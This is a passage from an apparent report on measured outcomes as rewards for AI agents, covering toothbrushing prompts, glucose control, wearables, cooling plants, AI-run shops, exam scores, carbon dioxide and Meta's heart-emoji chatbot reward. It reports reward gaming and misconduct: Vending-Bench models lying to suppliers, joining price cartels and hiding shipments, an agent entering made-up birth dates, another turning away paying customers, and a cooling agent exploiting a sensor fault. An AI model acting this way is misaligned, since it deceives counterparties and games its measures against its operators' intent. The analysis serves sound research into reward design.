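| B | Seconds of brushing | Skipped or hurried sessions |
| − P | Seconds of brushing with too much pressure | Credit for scrubbing too hard |
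| Cap of 180 | No credit beyond three minutes | Training the agent to encourage over-brushing |
| ξ₁ term | Cost of a prompt to someone who already brushes well (recent average B̄ above 111 seconds) and has had prompts on more than about half of recent occasions (Ā above 0.5) | Pestering people who need little help |
| ξ₂ term | Cost of a prompt to anyone who has had prompts on more than about 80% of recent occasions | Wearing out any user, however they brush |

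Suppose a user brushes for 150 seconds, 20 of them too hard, so that Q is 130. Their recent average is also 130, and they have received prompts on 60% of recent occasions. In 2022 the team planned to set both weights, ξ₁ and ξ₂, at 100, subject to review before the trial. With those weights, the reward for the session is 130 if the agent sent no prompt and 30 if it did. A prompt would therefore have to add more than 100 seconds to raise the reward. The cap makes that impossible unless the user would otherwise have brushed for less than 80 seconds, so for good brushers the penalty comes close to a ban on prompts.

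The team trains the agent on R but evaluates it on Q, the brushing itself. They use separate measures because the agent runs a *bandit* algorithm, which optimises only the immediate reward of each decision. An algorithm that planned ahead would have to learn how today's prompt changes next week's behaviour, and 140 noisy decisions per person are too few for that. The designers instead use the cost term to build in their belief about the long-run harm.

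In simulations, the version with no cost term produced the worst brushing in every condition. This supports the cost term less than it appears to, because the simulated users became less responsive under exactly the conditions that trigger the cost. The penalty therefore matched the harm it was meant to prevent. The team also had to assume how strongly people would respond to prompts, because the simulator was built on older brushing data from people who had received none.

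The reward also keeps rising until three minutes of brushing, although dentists recommend two. It ignores where in the mouth the user brushed, so two minutes on the front teeth earn as much as two minutes on all of them. The team considered including location, but the reading appeared in only about 82% of sessions in a pilot study because the user had to stand near the charging dock. *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds that only the first brushing after each decision counts, so repeated brushing brings no extra reward.

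### What the Oralytics agent learned

The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, each taking part for 70 days. The agent pooled everyone's data and updated itself every Sunday. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses 72 of the patients, because a fault corrupted the data of the other seven.

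The researchers tested whether the agent had really learned when prompts help. An agent that acts partly at random can appear to find a pattern by luck, so for each of 16 situations they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in that situation, then compared the real agent's estimates with the simulated ones. The agent had learned that a prompt helps in the evening for someone who had been brushing for about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It had also learned not to send a prompt in the morning to someone who averaged about 100 seconds and had opened the app. For poor brushers in the morning who had received more prompts, its estimate had climbed steadily and looked like learning, but the simulations produced the same pattern by chance.

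These results concern the agent's estimates about prompts. The trial's main analysis, of whether the prompts improved brushing, does not appear to have been published.

The latest results suggest that many prompts came too late to help. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined 69 of the patients. The app had scheduled prompts using the brushing times patients gave at enrollment. In 47.6% of the 1,808 half-days with both a prompt and a brushing session, the person brushed before the prompt arrived.

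If the agent sends prompts at random, it won't credit late prompts with brushing that had already happened, because that brushing is just as common when it sends nothing. But late prompts still lower the measured effect. If a timely prompt adds 20 seconds of brushing and half of all prompts come late, the measured gain averages about 10 seconds, and the agent may assign little value to sending prompts.

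A follow-up trial now uses a predicted brushing time for each person. Among its first 20 participants, 59% of the predicted times were followed by brushing within three hours, compared with 49% of the times participants had supplied themselves. Within one hour, the figures were 19% and 26%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These early figures cover only timing. According to its registry entry, UCLA's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, the trial is planned to include 230 adults over 19 weeks and compare the whole digital programme with ordinary instruction. That comparison should show whether people brush better, but it won't separate the agent's effect from that of the other coaching.

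Ordinary software faults also interfered with the signal. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Oralytics depended on an outside system for its toothbrush data and could only check that the data arrived in the right format. Early in the trial, a server did not wait long enough to collect the agent's schedules and sent some participants blank ones. An agent that learns from such data needs a record of which prompts reached the phone, as well as which ones it chose to send.

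### Blood glucose and insulin doses

People with diabetes need to keep their blood glucose from rising too high, which damages blood vessels and nerves over years, or falling too low, which can cause confusion or unconsciousness within minutes. A continuous glucose monitor is a small sensor worn on the skin, with a filament that measures glucose in the fluid between cells every few minutes. Glucose in that fluid typically lags blood glucose by around five to fifteen minutes, and current monitors are off by roughly 8% to 10% on average.

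The delay matters most when glucose is changing fast. If blood glucose is falling by 2 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) each minute and the sensor is ten minutes behind, the monitor shows 85 when blood glucose is already 65, below the usual threshold for low blood glucose of 70.

Researchers often turn the reading into a reward with the Magni risk function, which *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) gives as

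risk = 10 · (3.5506 · (log(g)^0.8353 − 3.7932))²

where g is glucose in mg/dL and the logarithm is natural. The agent's reward is the negative of the risk, so lower risk earns more.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Risk |
|---|---|
| 50 | 56.3 |
| 70 | 25.0 |
| 100 | 5.7 |
| 139 | 0.0 |
| 180 | 3.5 |
| 280 | 25.0 |

A fall of about 70 from the ideal point is penalised as much as a rise of about 140, because low glucose can do harm much faster. The ideal point is a choice, and this one gives a healthy fasting level of 100 a worse score than 180, the top of the usual target range, so an agent trained on the function would aim rather high. Sensor delay also directly affects the reward. In the example of falling glucose, the agent is penalised for a risk of only 12.7 when the true risk is 30.8.

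The unit of measurement matters too. *Diabetes Lifestyle Medicine Treatment Assistance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses the negative Magni risk as a reward but lists glucose in millimoles per litre, a unit about 18 times larger than mg/dL. With constants meant for mg/dL, a reward computed in millimoles per litre would keep increasing as glucose rose to lethal levels. In working code, this error would train a dangerous agent, but here it is presumably a misprint, since the paper describes a function that penalises low glucose more than high.

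Delay is also a problem for insulin dosing, because a dose acts over hours and its effects overlap with those of meals and earlier doses. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by rewarding the agent for how much its action is predicted to lower risk over the next two hours, compared with doing nothing. Glucose will rise after a large meal whatever the agent does, and this reward doesn't penalize the agent for the unavoidable part of the rise. The prediction comes from a simplified model of the body, so errors in that model become errors in the reward, as with the predicted pulse in the driving experiment.

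These dosing agents learned on simulated patients. *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used 30 virtual people, ten each of children, adolescents and adults, in a version of a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. Its agent was rewarded for time in the target range and penalized for using too much insulin. *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (2023) modified the same kind of simulator so that any reading above 200 ends the run as a "hyperglycemic death", although many people with diabetes pass 200 after a meal. Such experiments can compare algorithms safely, but they reveal little about how an agent would handle illness, forgotten meals or a loose sensor. Trials in people have begun. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Insulin Recommendations and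 Therapy Outcomes* (2025) cites a proof-of-concept trial of reinforcement learning in type 2 diabetes.

### How accurate wearables are

A wristband estimates steps from arm movement, heart rate from light reflected by the skin, and sleep from both signals. As a rough guide, these devices measure heart rate to within about 3% on average, miscount steps by around 10%, and tend to overestimate sleep, often by more than 10%. Accuracy varies with the device and the wearer's activity. For example, a wristband misses steps when the wearer pushes a pram, because the wrist stays still, and it can count arm-waving as steps.

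*Keeping Pace with Wearables*, a review of 24 earlier reviews covering 249 validation studies, found that researchers had validated only about 11% of consumer devices for at least one measurement. The existing studies are hard to combine. *Advancement in wrist worn physical activity trackers* covers 47 studies but gives no pooled figure because they differed too much in their participants, devices and reference methods.

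A constant measurement error has little effect on a reward based on changes, but an error that varies with behaviour can mislead the agent. If a fitness band undercounts steps only on slow walks, the agent will favour messages that prompt brisk walks, even for users who would benefit more from a long stroll.

Step counts also don't measure health directly. *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring* found seven reviews of whether wearing a tracker increases physical activity. All seven concluded that it does, but they measured activity by counting steps, so they provide no direct evidence on blood pressure or disease.

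### When the device comes off

*Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the protocol for a year-long HeartSteps trial in overweight adults, asked participants to wear their Fitbit for at least ten hours a day. A later analysis of that trial, *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior*, selected ten participants who were missing less than 40% of their data and whose data varied enough within each day, so its results describe unusually diligent users.

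Data missing at random, such as when a battery runs flat, mostly slows learning. The greater danger is that the agent's own messages affect whether people wear the device. Suppose a user takes 10,000 steps on three days a week and 3,000 on the other four, for an average of 6,000 steps a day. The agent's reward is the user's average daily step count on days when they wear the device.

The agent starts sending messages, which add 500 steps a day in the first week. By the second week, the user is tired of the messages and wears the band only for long walks. On quiet days, the user has no step count to keep up and walks only 2,000 steps. This continues through the fourth week.

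| | No messages | Messages, week 1 | Messages, weeks 2–4 | Messages, all four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days with the band on | 28 of 28 | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 | 16 of 28 |
| Steps actually walked per day | 6,000 | 6,500 | 5,429 | 5,696 |
| Steps recorded per day of wear | 6,000 | 6,500 | 10,000 | 8,469 |

The recorded average rises by 41% while actual walking falls by 5%. Training on this reward would make the agent send more of the messages that drove the user to take off the band.

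Filling in the missing days does not necessarily fix this. If the designer assumes that each was an ordinary quiet day of 3,000 steps, the average is 6,125, still above 6,000, because the messages also changed what happened on the missing days. Counting missing days as zero gives 4,839, which is at least on the correct side of 6,000. But an agent could then raise its reward by persuading people to wear the band more, even if they walked no further. Oralytics has a similar problem, since someone who takes an ordinary toothbrush on holiday appears to have stopped brushing.

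Sending messages at random doesn't solve the problem either, because the data go missing after the agent has acted. Designers can track wear time as a separate outcome, and if it falls, they know not to trust the step average. They can also check the result against a measure that doesn't depend on the band, such as a blood test at a clinic.

*Precision Physical Activity Prescription via Reinforcement Learning for Functional Actions* (Lin, Miao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a measure. Its algorithm recommends how a person should distribute daily steps over a period of time to lower the risk of heart and metabolic disease, rather than to raise the step count. It learns from records in the All of Us programme, which include months of step counts and repeated health measurements. Because these records are observational, the algorithm may attribute to walking benefits that come from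 being well enough to walk.

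## Energy use, carbon dioxide, exam results and profit as rewards

A wristband measures only the person a health agent is trying to influence, but other proposed rewards come from buildings, shops, schools and the atmosphere, where the agent may be one cause among many. A controller that adjusts a cooling plant can cause much of the change in electricity use that remains after its designers allow for the weather. An agent that runs a small shop makes most of the decisions behind the shop's profit, though customers and rivals also affect it. A student's exam mark depends on years of other teaching as well as the agent's, and atmospheric carbon dioxide depends on factories, forests and oceans worldwide.

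### Energy use in cooling plants

Large buildings often cool their air with chilled water. Refrigeration machines called chillers cool the water, pumps circulate it, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. The best combination of temperatures, flow rates and running machines changes with the weather and with the *load*, the amount of heat the plant must remove. The electricity meter shows the effect of a change in settings within minutes, which makes cooling a natural use for a measured reward.

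Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane at a university and at a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. The reward for each five-minute step was

r = −(energy used by the cooling plant)

This reward alone is highest when the plant is off, so the agent also had to meet constraints reflecting the building managers' other wishes. Of these, 59 limited the agent's settings and 24 limited later sensor readings, for example by capping the supply water's temperature.

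At each step, the agent generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and sensor readings that each combination would produce over the next 15 minutes. The agent discarded combinations that seemed likely to break a limit. It then usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the networks disagreed. In 5% of steps, it tried a promising but less certain option. If the constraints ruled out every combination, the plant's ordinary rule-based controller took over.

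Another option is to subtract a penalty for discomfort from the reward. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) does this in a simulated data centre, weighting energy and comfort equally and scaling each by a constant. If power is in watts, those constants make the penalty for one degree outside the permitted range equal to the penalty for using 20 kilowatts, so the agent would let the temperature drift a degree out of range whenever that saved more than 20 kilowatts. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get building managers to specify this kind of trade-off between energy and comfort. Constraints were difficult too, because the managers had never had to write them all down, and some early sets left the agent with no permitted action.

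### Weather, load and faulty sensors

Comparing the agent's energy use with the ordinary controller's can easily mislead if the two run in different weather. Suppose a plant draws 500 kilowatts on cool days and 1,000 on hot days, whichever controller is running. If 60% of the agent's days are cool but only 40% of the ordinary controller's are, the plant averages 700 kilowatts under the agent and 800 under the ordinary controller. The agent appears to save 12.5%, but the whole difference comes from the weather.

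Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the agent and the ordinary controller for three months. They dropped data from the first two hours after each switch, when the previous controller's effects might linger, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and loads. The agent used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building, and it kept within the limits on sensor readings about as often as the ordinary controller. The team had tuned the ordinary controller beforehand, so savings against a typical plant might be larger.

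The savings were larger in cool weather and at low loads, when the plant had spare capacity and could be run in more ways. They also grew during the experiment, and Luo and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to learning, software fixes or the arrival of autumn.

It was also hard to attribute energy use to particular settings within the agent's own models. The ordinary controller had followed fixed rules, so many of the settings varied little in its records. Networks trained on those records predicted energy use well from the weather and load, but their predictions often didn't depend on the settings at all, which made them useless for choosing an action. The team fixed this by giving the networks fewer inputs and training them only on data from the agent's own experiments, even though the older records were about ten times as plentiful. They also tested whether the networks' predictions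 changed correctly when one setting changed, for example from two chillers to one.

Temperature sensors also drifted. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which saved energy and still produced a reading of exactly 45°F on the main pipe. If the main pipe's sensor was the faulty one, though, the water was 2°F too warm, and part of the agent's reward came from the fault.

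### Google's data centres and efficiency ratios

The best-known cooling result has a weaker baseline. In 2016, DeepMind reported that neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google data centre by 40%. The networks predicted *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computers. Human operators carried out the system's recommendations. The published graph covered one typical day, with the recommendations switched on and later off. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised the claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

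By 2018 a newer system was controlling the equipment directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the system's improvement over performance before AI control grew from 12% to around 30% in nine months. The comparison uses a running twelve-month figure, which evens out the seasons, but with a historical baseline, gains from new equipment or a change in load can still be credited to the agent.

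Researchers disagree about whether Google's system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as such without a public primary source, while Luo and colleagues call their own reinforcement learning algorithm similar to Google's. Both systems predict how much energy each possible action would use and choose one that uses little, so they have the same measurement problems whether or not Google's is classed as reinforcement learning.

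Google's PUE and the 2018 measure, energy per ton of cooling, are both ratios. Engineers use them because total energy use rises when a site does more work. But a ratio can improve while waste increases. Suppose the computers draw 10 megawatts and everything else draws 1.2, for a PUE of 1.12. An agent lets the room warm up, which cuts cooling power by 0.1 megawatts but makes the fans inside the servers draw 0.2 more. Those fans count as computing in PUE, so it improves to 11.3 / 10.2 = 1.108, while the building's total draw rises from 11.2 to 11.3 megawatts. Energy per ton can also improve while waste increases, since a plant may run more efficiently per ton when it produces more cooling than anyone needs.

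A percentage cut in cooling energy also overstates the saving for a whole site. DeepMind equated its 40% cut in cooling energy with a 15% cut in all the energy that did not go to the computers. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, that saves about 1.6% of total electricity. *Agile Reinforcement Learning* quotes International Energy Agency figures that put data centres' electricity use at 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and a projected 945 in 2030. Better cooling can slow that growth slightly, but rewarding an agent for efficiency gives it no incentive to limit total use.

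Newer deployments vary in how well they measure savings. Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on existing records and ran it in a working data centre. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, it saved 14–21% of cooling energy without breaking safety or operating limits. FLUIX AI (2026), a vendor, announced that its system had controlled the cooling at a data centre in Tennessee on its own for several months. Its saving of 0.4 megawatt-hours a day is modelled, so it depends on an estimate of what the old controls would have used. Phaidra's *breakthrough AI driven liquid cooling management* describes a reinforcement learning agent that reacts to a rise in computer power before the coolant heats up, and cuts the response delay from minutes to under ten seconds, which is a measure of speed rather than energy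 saved. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site would achieve.

### Profit in Project Vend

Profit is harder to attribute to an agent than energy use because customers, suppliers and competitors respond to what the agent does. Most experiments so far have given the model profit as a goal in the prompt rather than as a training reward, so they show how models trained for other purposes behave when told to make money, but not what training on profit would teach them.

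In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put a version of the AI model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling goods below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools for tracking stock and costs, and a second AI agent as chief executive. This agent set Claudius targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss.

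Weeks with negative profit margins largely disappeared. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. It also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. A manager who tracked only discounts would have seen a great improvement and missed the revenue lost to refunds and credits.

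Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite the chief executive. Requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer seemed to help more. Staff had also grown tired of pressing it for deals, which may explain some of the improvement. Because so many things changed at once, it isn't possible to tell how much each contributed.

Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful. If so, the models kept habits that an earlier reward had strengthened, even though their written goal was profit.

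### Vending-Bench and misconduct

Simulation removes some of these complications because testers can repeat the same year several times. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and answers complaints. Andon Labs tells the model in the prompt that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. The score therefore excludes unsold stock and any goodwill that would bring customers back the following year.

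Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports both the models' balances and their conduct. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. The balances below are averages from solo runs, but some of the conduct comes from "arena" games, in which models run competing vending machines at the same location.

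| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for; sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds |
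| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds; rejected collusion about thirty times |

Astra, the most successful model in the table, was the honest one, so misconduct was not necessary for a high balance. But the balance alone cannot be used to detect misconduct, since GPT-6 Sol lied and finished within 7% of Astra. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and told another supplier that it paid $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price. If the final balance had been a training reward, the lie would have increased that reward, and training would have made similar lies more likely. The balance was not used for training, so the experiment shows only that the model was already willing to lie. Training models to win sales from simulated buyers tests the effect of such a reward more directly.

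A year-end balance would also be a crude training signal, because the same number would apply to all 3,000 to 6,000 messages in a run, whether they were lies or honest bargaining.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. By November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the ranking with $16,484, while Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Fable recalled details of the benchmark from a paper about it and suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were traps. It placed small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of the low score. The balance measures both business skill and how a model behaves when it believes the money is imaginary.

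High balances are also hard to interpret without a simple baseline. *AutoVend* (2026) had five language-model agents run a network of vending machines where every restocking visit cost money. Four of the five did worse than a conventional rule-based method for controlling stock.

### Real businesses and performance targets

In late 2026 Andon Labs moved the test to real money with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI agents invented and ran their own online businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three models each ran five businesses, with $1,000 for each.

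| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra had the smallest loss of the three models, although it sold nothing. It spent little on advertising and read a rule about delivery within 24 hours so strictly that it turned away paying customers. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all three models, much as the simulated car in McDuff and Kapoor's experiment avoided collisions by barely moving. The short test favored inaction even more, because advertising costs money immediately but may take weeks to pay off. The losses also exclude the cost of running the models.

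Conduct again varied independently of profit. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable refused to. Neither behavior counted in the profit ranking.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li et al., 2025) tested performance targets more systematically. It gave 12 models 40 workplace tasks, each with a numerical target that was easier to reach by breaking a legal, ethical or safety rule. Some versions of the tasks ordered the agent to reach the target, and others only created pressure to do so. Depending on the model, agents broke rules in 1.3% to 71.4% of runs. These targets were also in the prompt, and the models date from 2025, but the range suggests that a model's earlier training strongly affects whether it breaks a rule to reach a target.

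### Exam results and score inflation

An exam tests a small sample of a larger body of knowledge. Suppose a Spanish course covers 5,000 words and a student knows 2,000 of them, or 40%. A test of 50 randomly chosen words will give a score of about 40%, though chance will typically move it by about 7 percentage points. The score is a fair estimate of the student's vocabulary as long as the student has not prepared for those particular words.

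Now suppose the examiners always draw from the same 500 words, of which the student knows 200. A tutor that teaches the other 300 raises the score from 40% to 100%, but the student's share of the course vocabulary rises only from 40% to 46%. Education researchers call this *score inflation*, which means that scores rise more than students' knowledge does.

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) describes a large American school district that had replaced one standardised test with another. Third-grade mathematics scores dropped by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then recovered over the next four years as teachers became familiar with it. The researchers then gave a sample of students the old test, and scores were about half a year lower than when the district had used it. Apparently, teachers had become better at preparing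 students for whichever test counted, without improving their mathematics in general.

In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a test that carried rewards and penalties for schools. Fourth-grade reading scores on it rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994, a very large gain for two years. Kentucky's scores on a national reading test with no such consequences did not rise.

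Daniel Koretz, who worked on both cases, distinguishes several ways teachers respond to pressure. They may teach more effectively, move time from untested to tested material, or coach students to exploit the quirks of a particular test, for example by eliminating unlikely answers. Some of these responses help students, so a higher score usually reflects both real learning and inflation, and the score alone doesn't show how much of each.

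A few teachers change their students' answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched Chicago school records for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and for unlikely patterns of answers, such as many students giving the same run of correct answers to hard questions after missing easier ones. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, and found that it responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. When the district retested some of the suspected classes under supervision, their scores fell sharply, while those of classes with apparently good teachers held up.

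Schools can also change whose scores count. *Accountability, Ability and Disability* (Figlio and Getzler, 2002) found that Florida schools classified more low-performing students as disabled after the state introduced a testing regime that left many disabled students out of schools' grades. Reclassifying these students raises a school's recorded average by removing low scores.

Training a tutoring agent on exam results could produce the same behaviour, even though the agent has no job to lose. If lessons on recurring question types are followed by higher marks, the algorithm makes the agent more likely to give those lessons. The agent may find such patterns faster than a teacher because it can learn from thousands of students taking the same exam. It might also learn to discourage weak students from entering. An agent that supplied answers during an online test would be tampering, like the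 teachers who altered answer sheets.

The choice of score to reward matters even without cheating. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students mathematics practice either without AI or with one of two AI tutors. Students with a standard chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken unaided. The second tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% but had no significant effect on exam scores. Using practice scores as the reward would therefore have credited the chatbot despite its harm to learning, and would have exaggerated the benefit of the second tutor.

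An exam taken without help is a better signal, but the results come slowly and also depend on the student's ability, schoolteacher and family. Random assignment, which Bastani and colleagues used with classes, can show which tutor is better, but not which of that tutor's several hundred lessons helped.

### Carbon dioxide levels

Silver and Sutton's suggestion of rewarding a science agent for observed carbon dioxide levels has the worst attribution problem of all. The size of the problem follows from the mass of the atmosphere. Dry air weighs about 5.13 × 10¹⁸ kilograms in total and contains about 1.77 × 10²⁰ moles of gas (a mole is a fixed number of molecules). One part per million (ppm) is therefore 1.77 × 10¹⁴ moles. A mole of carbon dioxide weighs 44 grams, so

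1 ppm ≈ 1.77 × 10¹⁴ × 44 grams ≈ 7.8 billion tonnes

Suppose an agent's discovery prevents a million tonnes of emissions, roughly what a couple of hundred thousand cars emit in a year. The reading is then lower than it would have been by

1,000,000 / 7,800,000,000 ≈ 0.00013 ppm

Oceans and plants would have absorbed about half of those emissions anyway, so the lasting difference is smaller still.

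| Source of variation | Size in ppm | Multiple of the agent's effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's million tonnes | 0.00013 | 1 |
| Error in a very good measurement | about 0.1 | about 800 |
| Difference between the rises of 2022–23 and 2023–24 | 1.2 | about 9,400 |
| Seasonal swing at Mauna Loa, Hawaii | about 6 | about 47,000 |

The third row uses World Meteorological Organization figures. Atmospheric carbon dioxide rose by 2.3 ppm from 2022 to 2023 and by 3.5 ppm from 2023 to 2024. Much of the difference came from fires and weaker absorption by land and oceans. An agent that prevented a million tonnes of emissions in the second period would have received a worse reward than one that did nothing in the first.

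Collecting more data would not make the carbon dioxide reading a usable reward. If the yearly rise varies randomly by about half a ppm, a designer would need around 60 million years of readings before the effect of an agent preventing a million tonnes of emissions every year stood out clearly from chance. Even preventing 780 million tonnes, more than Germany emits in a year, would change the reading by only 0.1 ppm.

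Designers would therefore have to reward an estimate of emissions prevented. The usual method multiplies an amount of activity by an emission factor, such as megawatt-hours of electricity by tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. The agent's actions change the estimate, but it is not a measurement of the atmosphere, and each part of the calculation can be wrong.

A reward based on average emission factors can credit an agent for savings that didn't happen. For example, an agent might move 1,000 megawatt-hours of demand from the evening to midday, when solar power lowers the grid's average emissions from 0.4 to 0.2 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The agent would get credit for saving 200 tonnes. But if a gas plant supplies any extra demand at both times, the plant burns as much gas as before and the real saving is zero. Emissions may also move outside the calculation, as when a factory closes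 and a foreign competitor makes the same goods.

The baseline is another problem, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the agent. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West et al., 2023) compared protected forests with similar unprotected ones. For the 18 projects with enough information, only about 6% of the expected carbon credits corresponded to additional emission reductions. The projects had predicted far more deforestation than occurred in the comparison forests.

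A reward based on estimated emission reductions can encourage extra pollution. Some chemical plants earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas thousands of times as potent as carbon dioxide. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) reports that plants raised their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for destroying more of it.

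## User ratings, reactions and engagement as rewards for chatbots

Chatbot companies can measure users' reactions more easily than a designer can measure an agent's effect on atmospheric carbon dioxide, because users react to a reply within seconds and the companies' servers record what they do. Some users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down or add an emoji. All users give *implicit feedback*, which is behaviour that designers interpret as a judgement of the chatbot, such as sending another message, leaving the chat or coming back the next day. *Engagement* is the industry's word for how often and how much people use a product.

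The usual reward for chatbots comes from paid annotators, who compare pairs of responses under written guidelines. Annotators don't have the user's problem and never act on the answer, so users' reactions seem closer to measuring whether the answer helped. But most users react before acting on the answer, so many of their reactions are opinions about it rather than measurements of its consequences.

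### Choosing the heart reaction at Meta

The fullest public account comes from Meta, where Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the Llama 3 language model to earn more heart emojis from users of the Meta AI chatbot (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). They wanted a signal that was clearly positive or negative, common enough to learn from, and linked to long-term satisfaction. Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages, but the chatbot has enough traffic to produce many hearts.

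To test the link with long-term satisfaction, the team checked which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users whose share of messages with hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The team controlled for how many prompts each person sent on the first day.

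This link implies only a small effect in practice, because 10 percentage points is a hundred times the average rate of hearts. The largest increase Meta later achieved was from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to stay, that increase would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. Hearts may also have no effect on whether people stay, since people who already like the chatbot probably both give more hearts and stay longer.

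The team then trained a small Llama model as a reward model to estimate the probability that a user would give a response a heart. They used a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the chatbot's response, and a label of 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 if not. They oversampled hearts to make up 10% of the examples, because only about one in a thousand ordinary messages received one. Given one later response with a heart and one without, the model scored the response with the heart higher 85% of the time.

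Its average scores also correlated strongly (0.95) with the changes in real hearts in ten past *A/B tests*, in which a company gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results. But Meta had not trained any of those ten versions to raise the score, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well the score would track hearts for a chatbot trained to raise it.

### What the heart reward changed

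Han and colleagues combined the heart model with two reward models built from annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which gave three versions of the chatbot. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. For every prompt, the chatbot wrote four responses, the reward model picked the best one, and training made that response more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

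| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase is 0.7% to 18.7%. It should be wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Meta randomised users, and one user can leave many hearts. The 9.7% increase could therefore be due to chance, though chance is a much less plausible explanation for the 28% increase.

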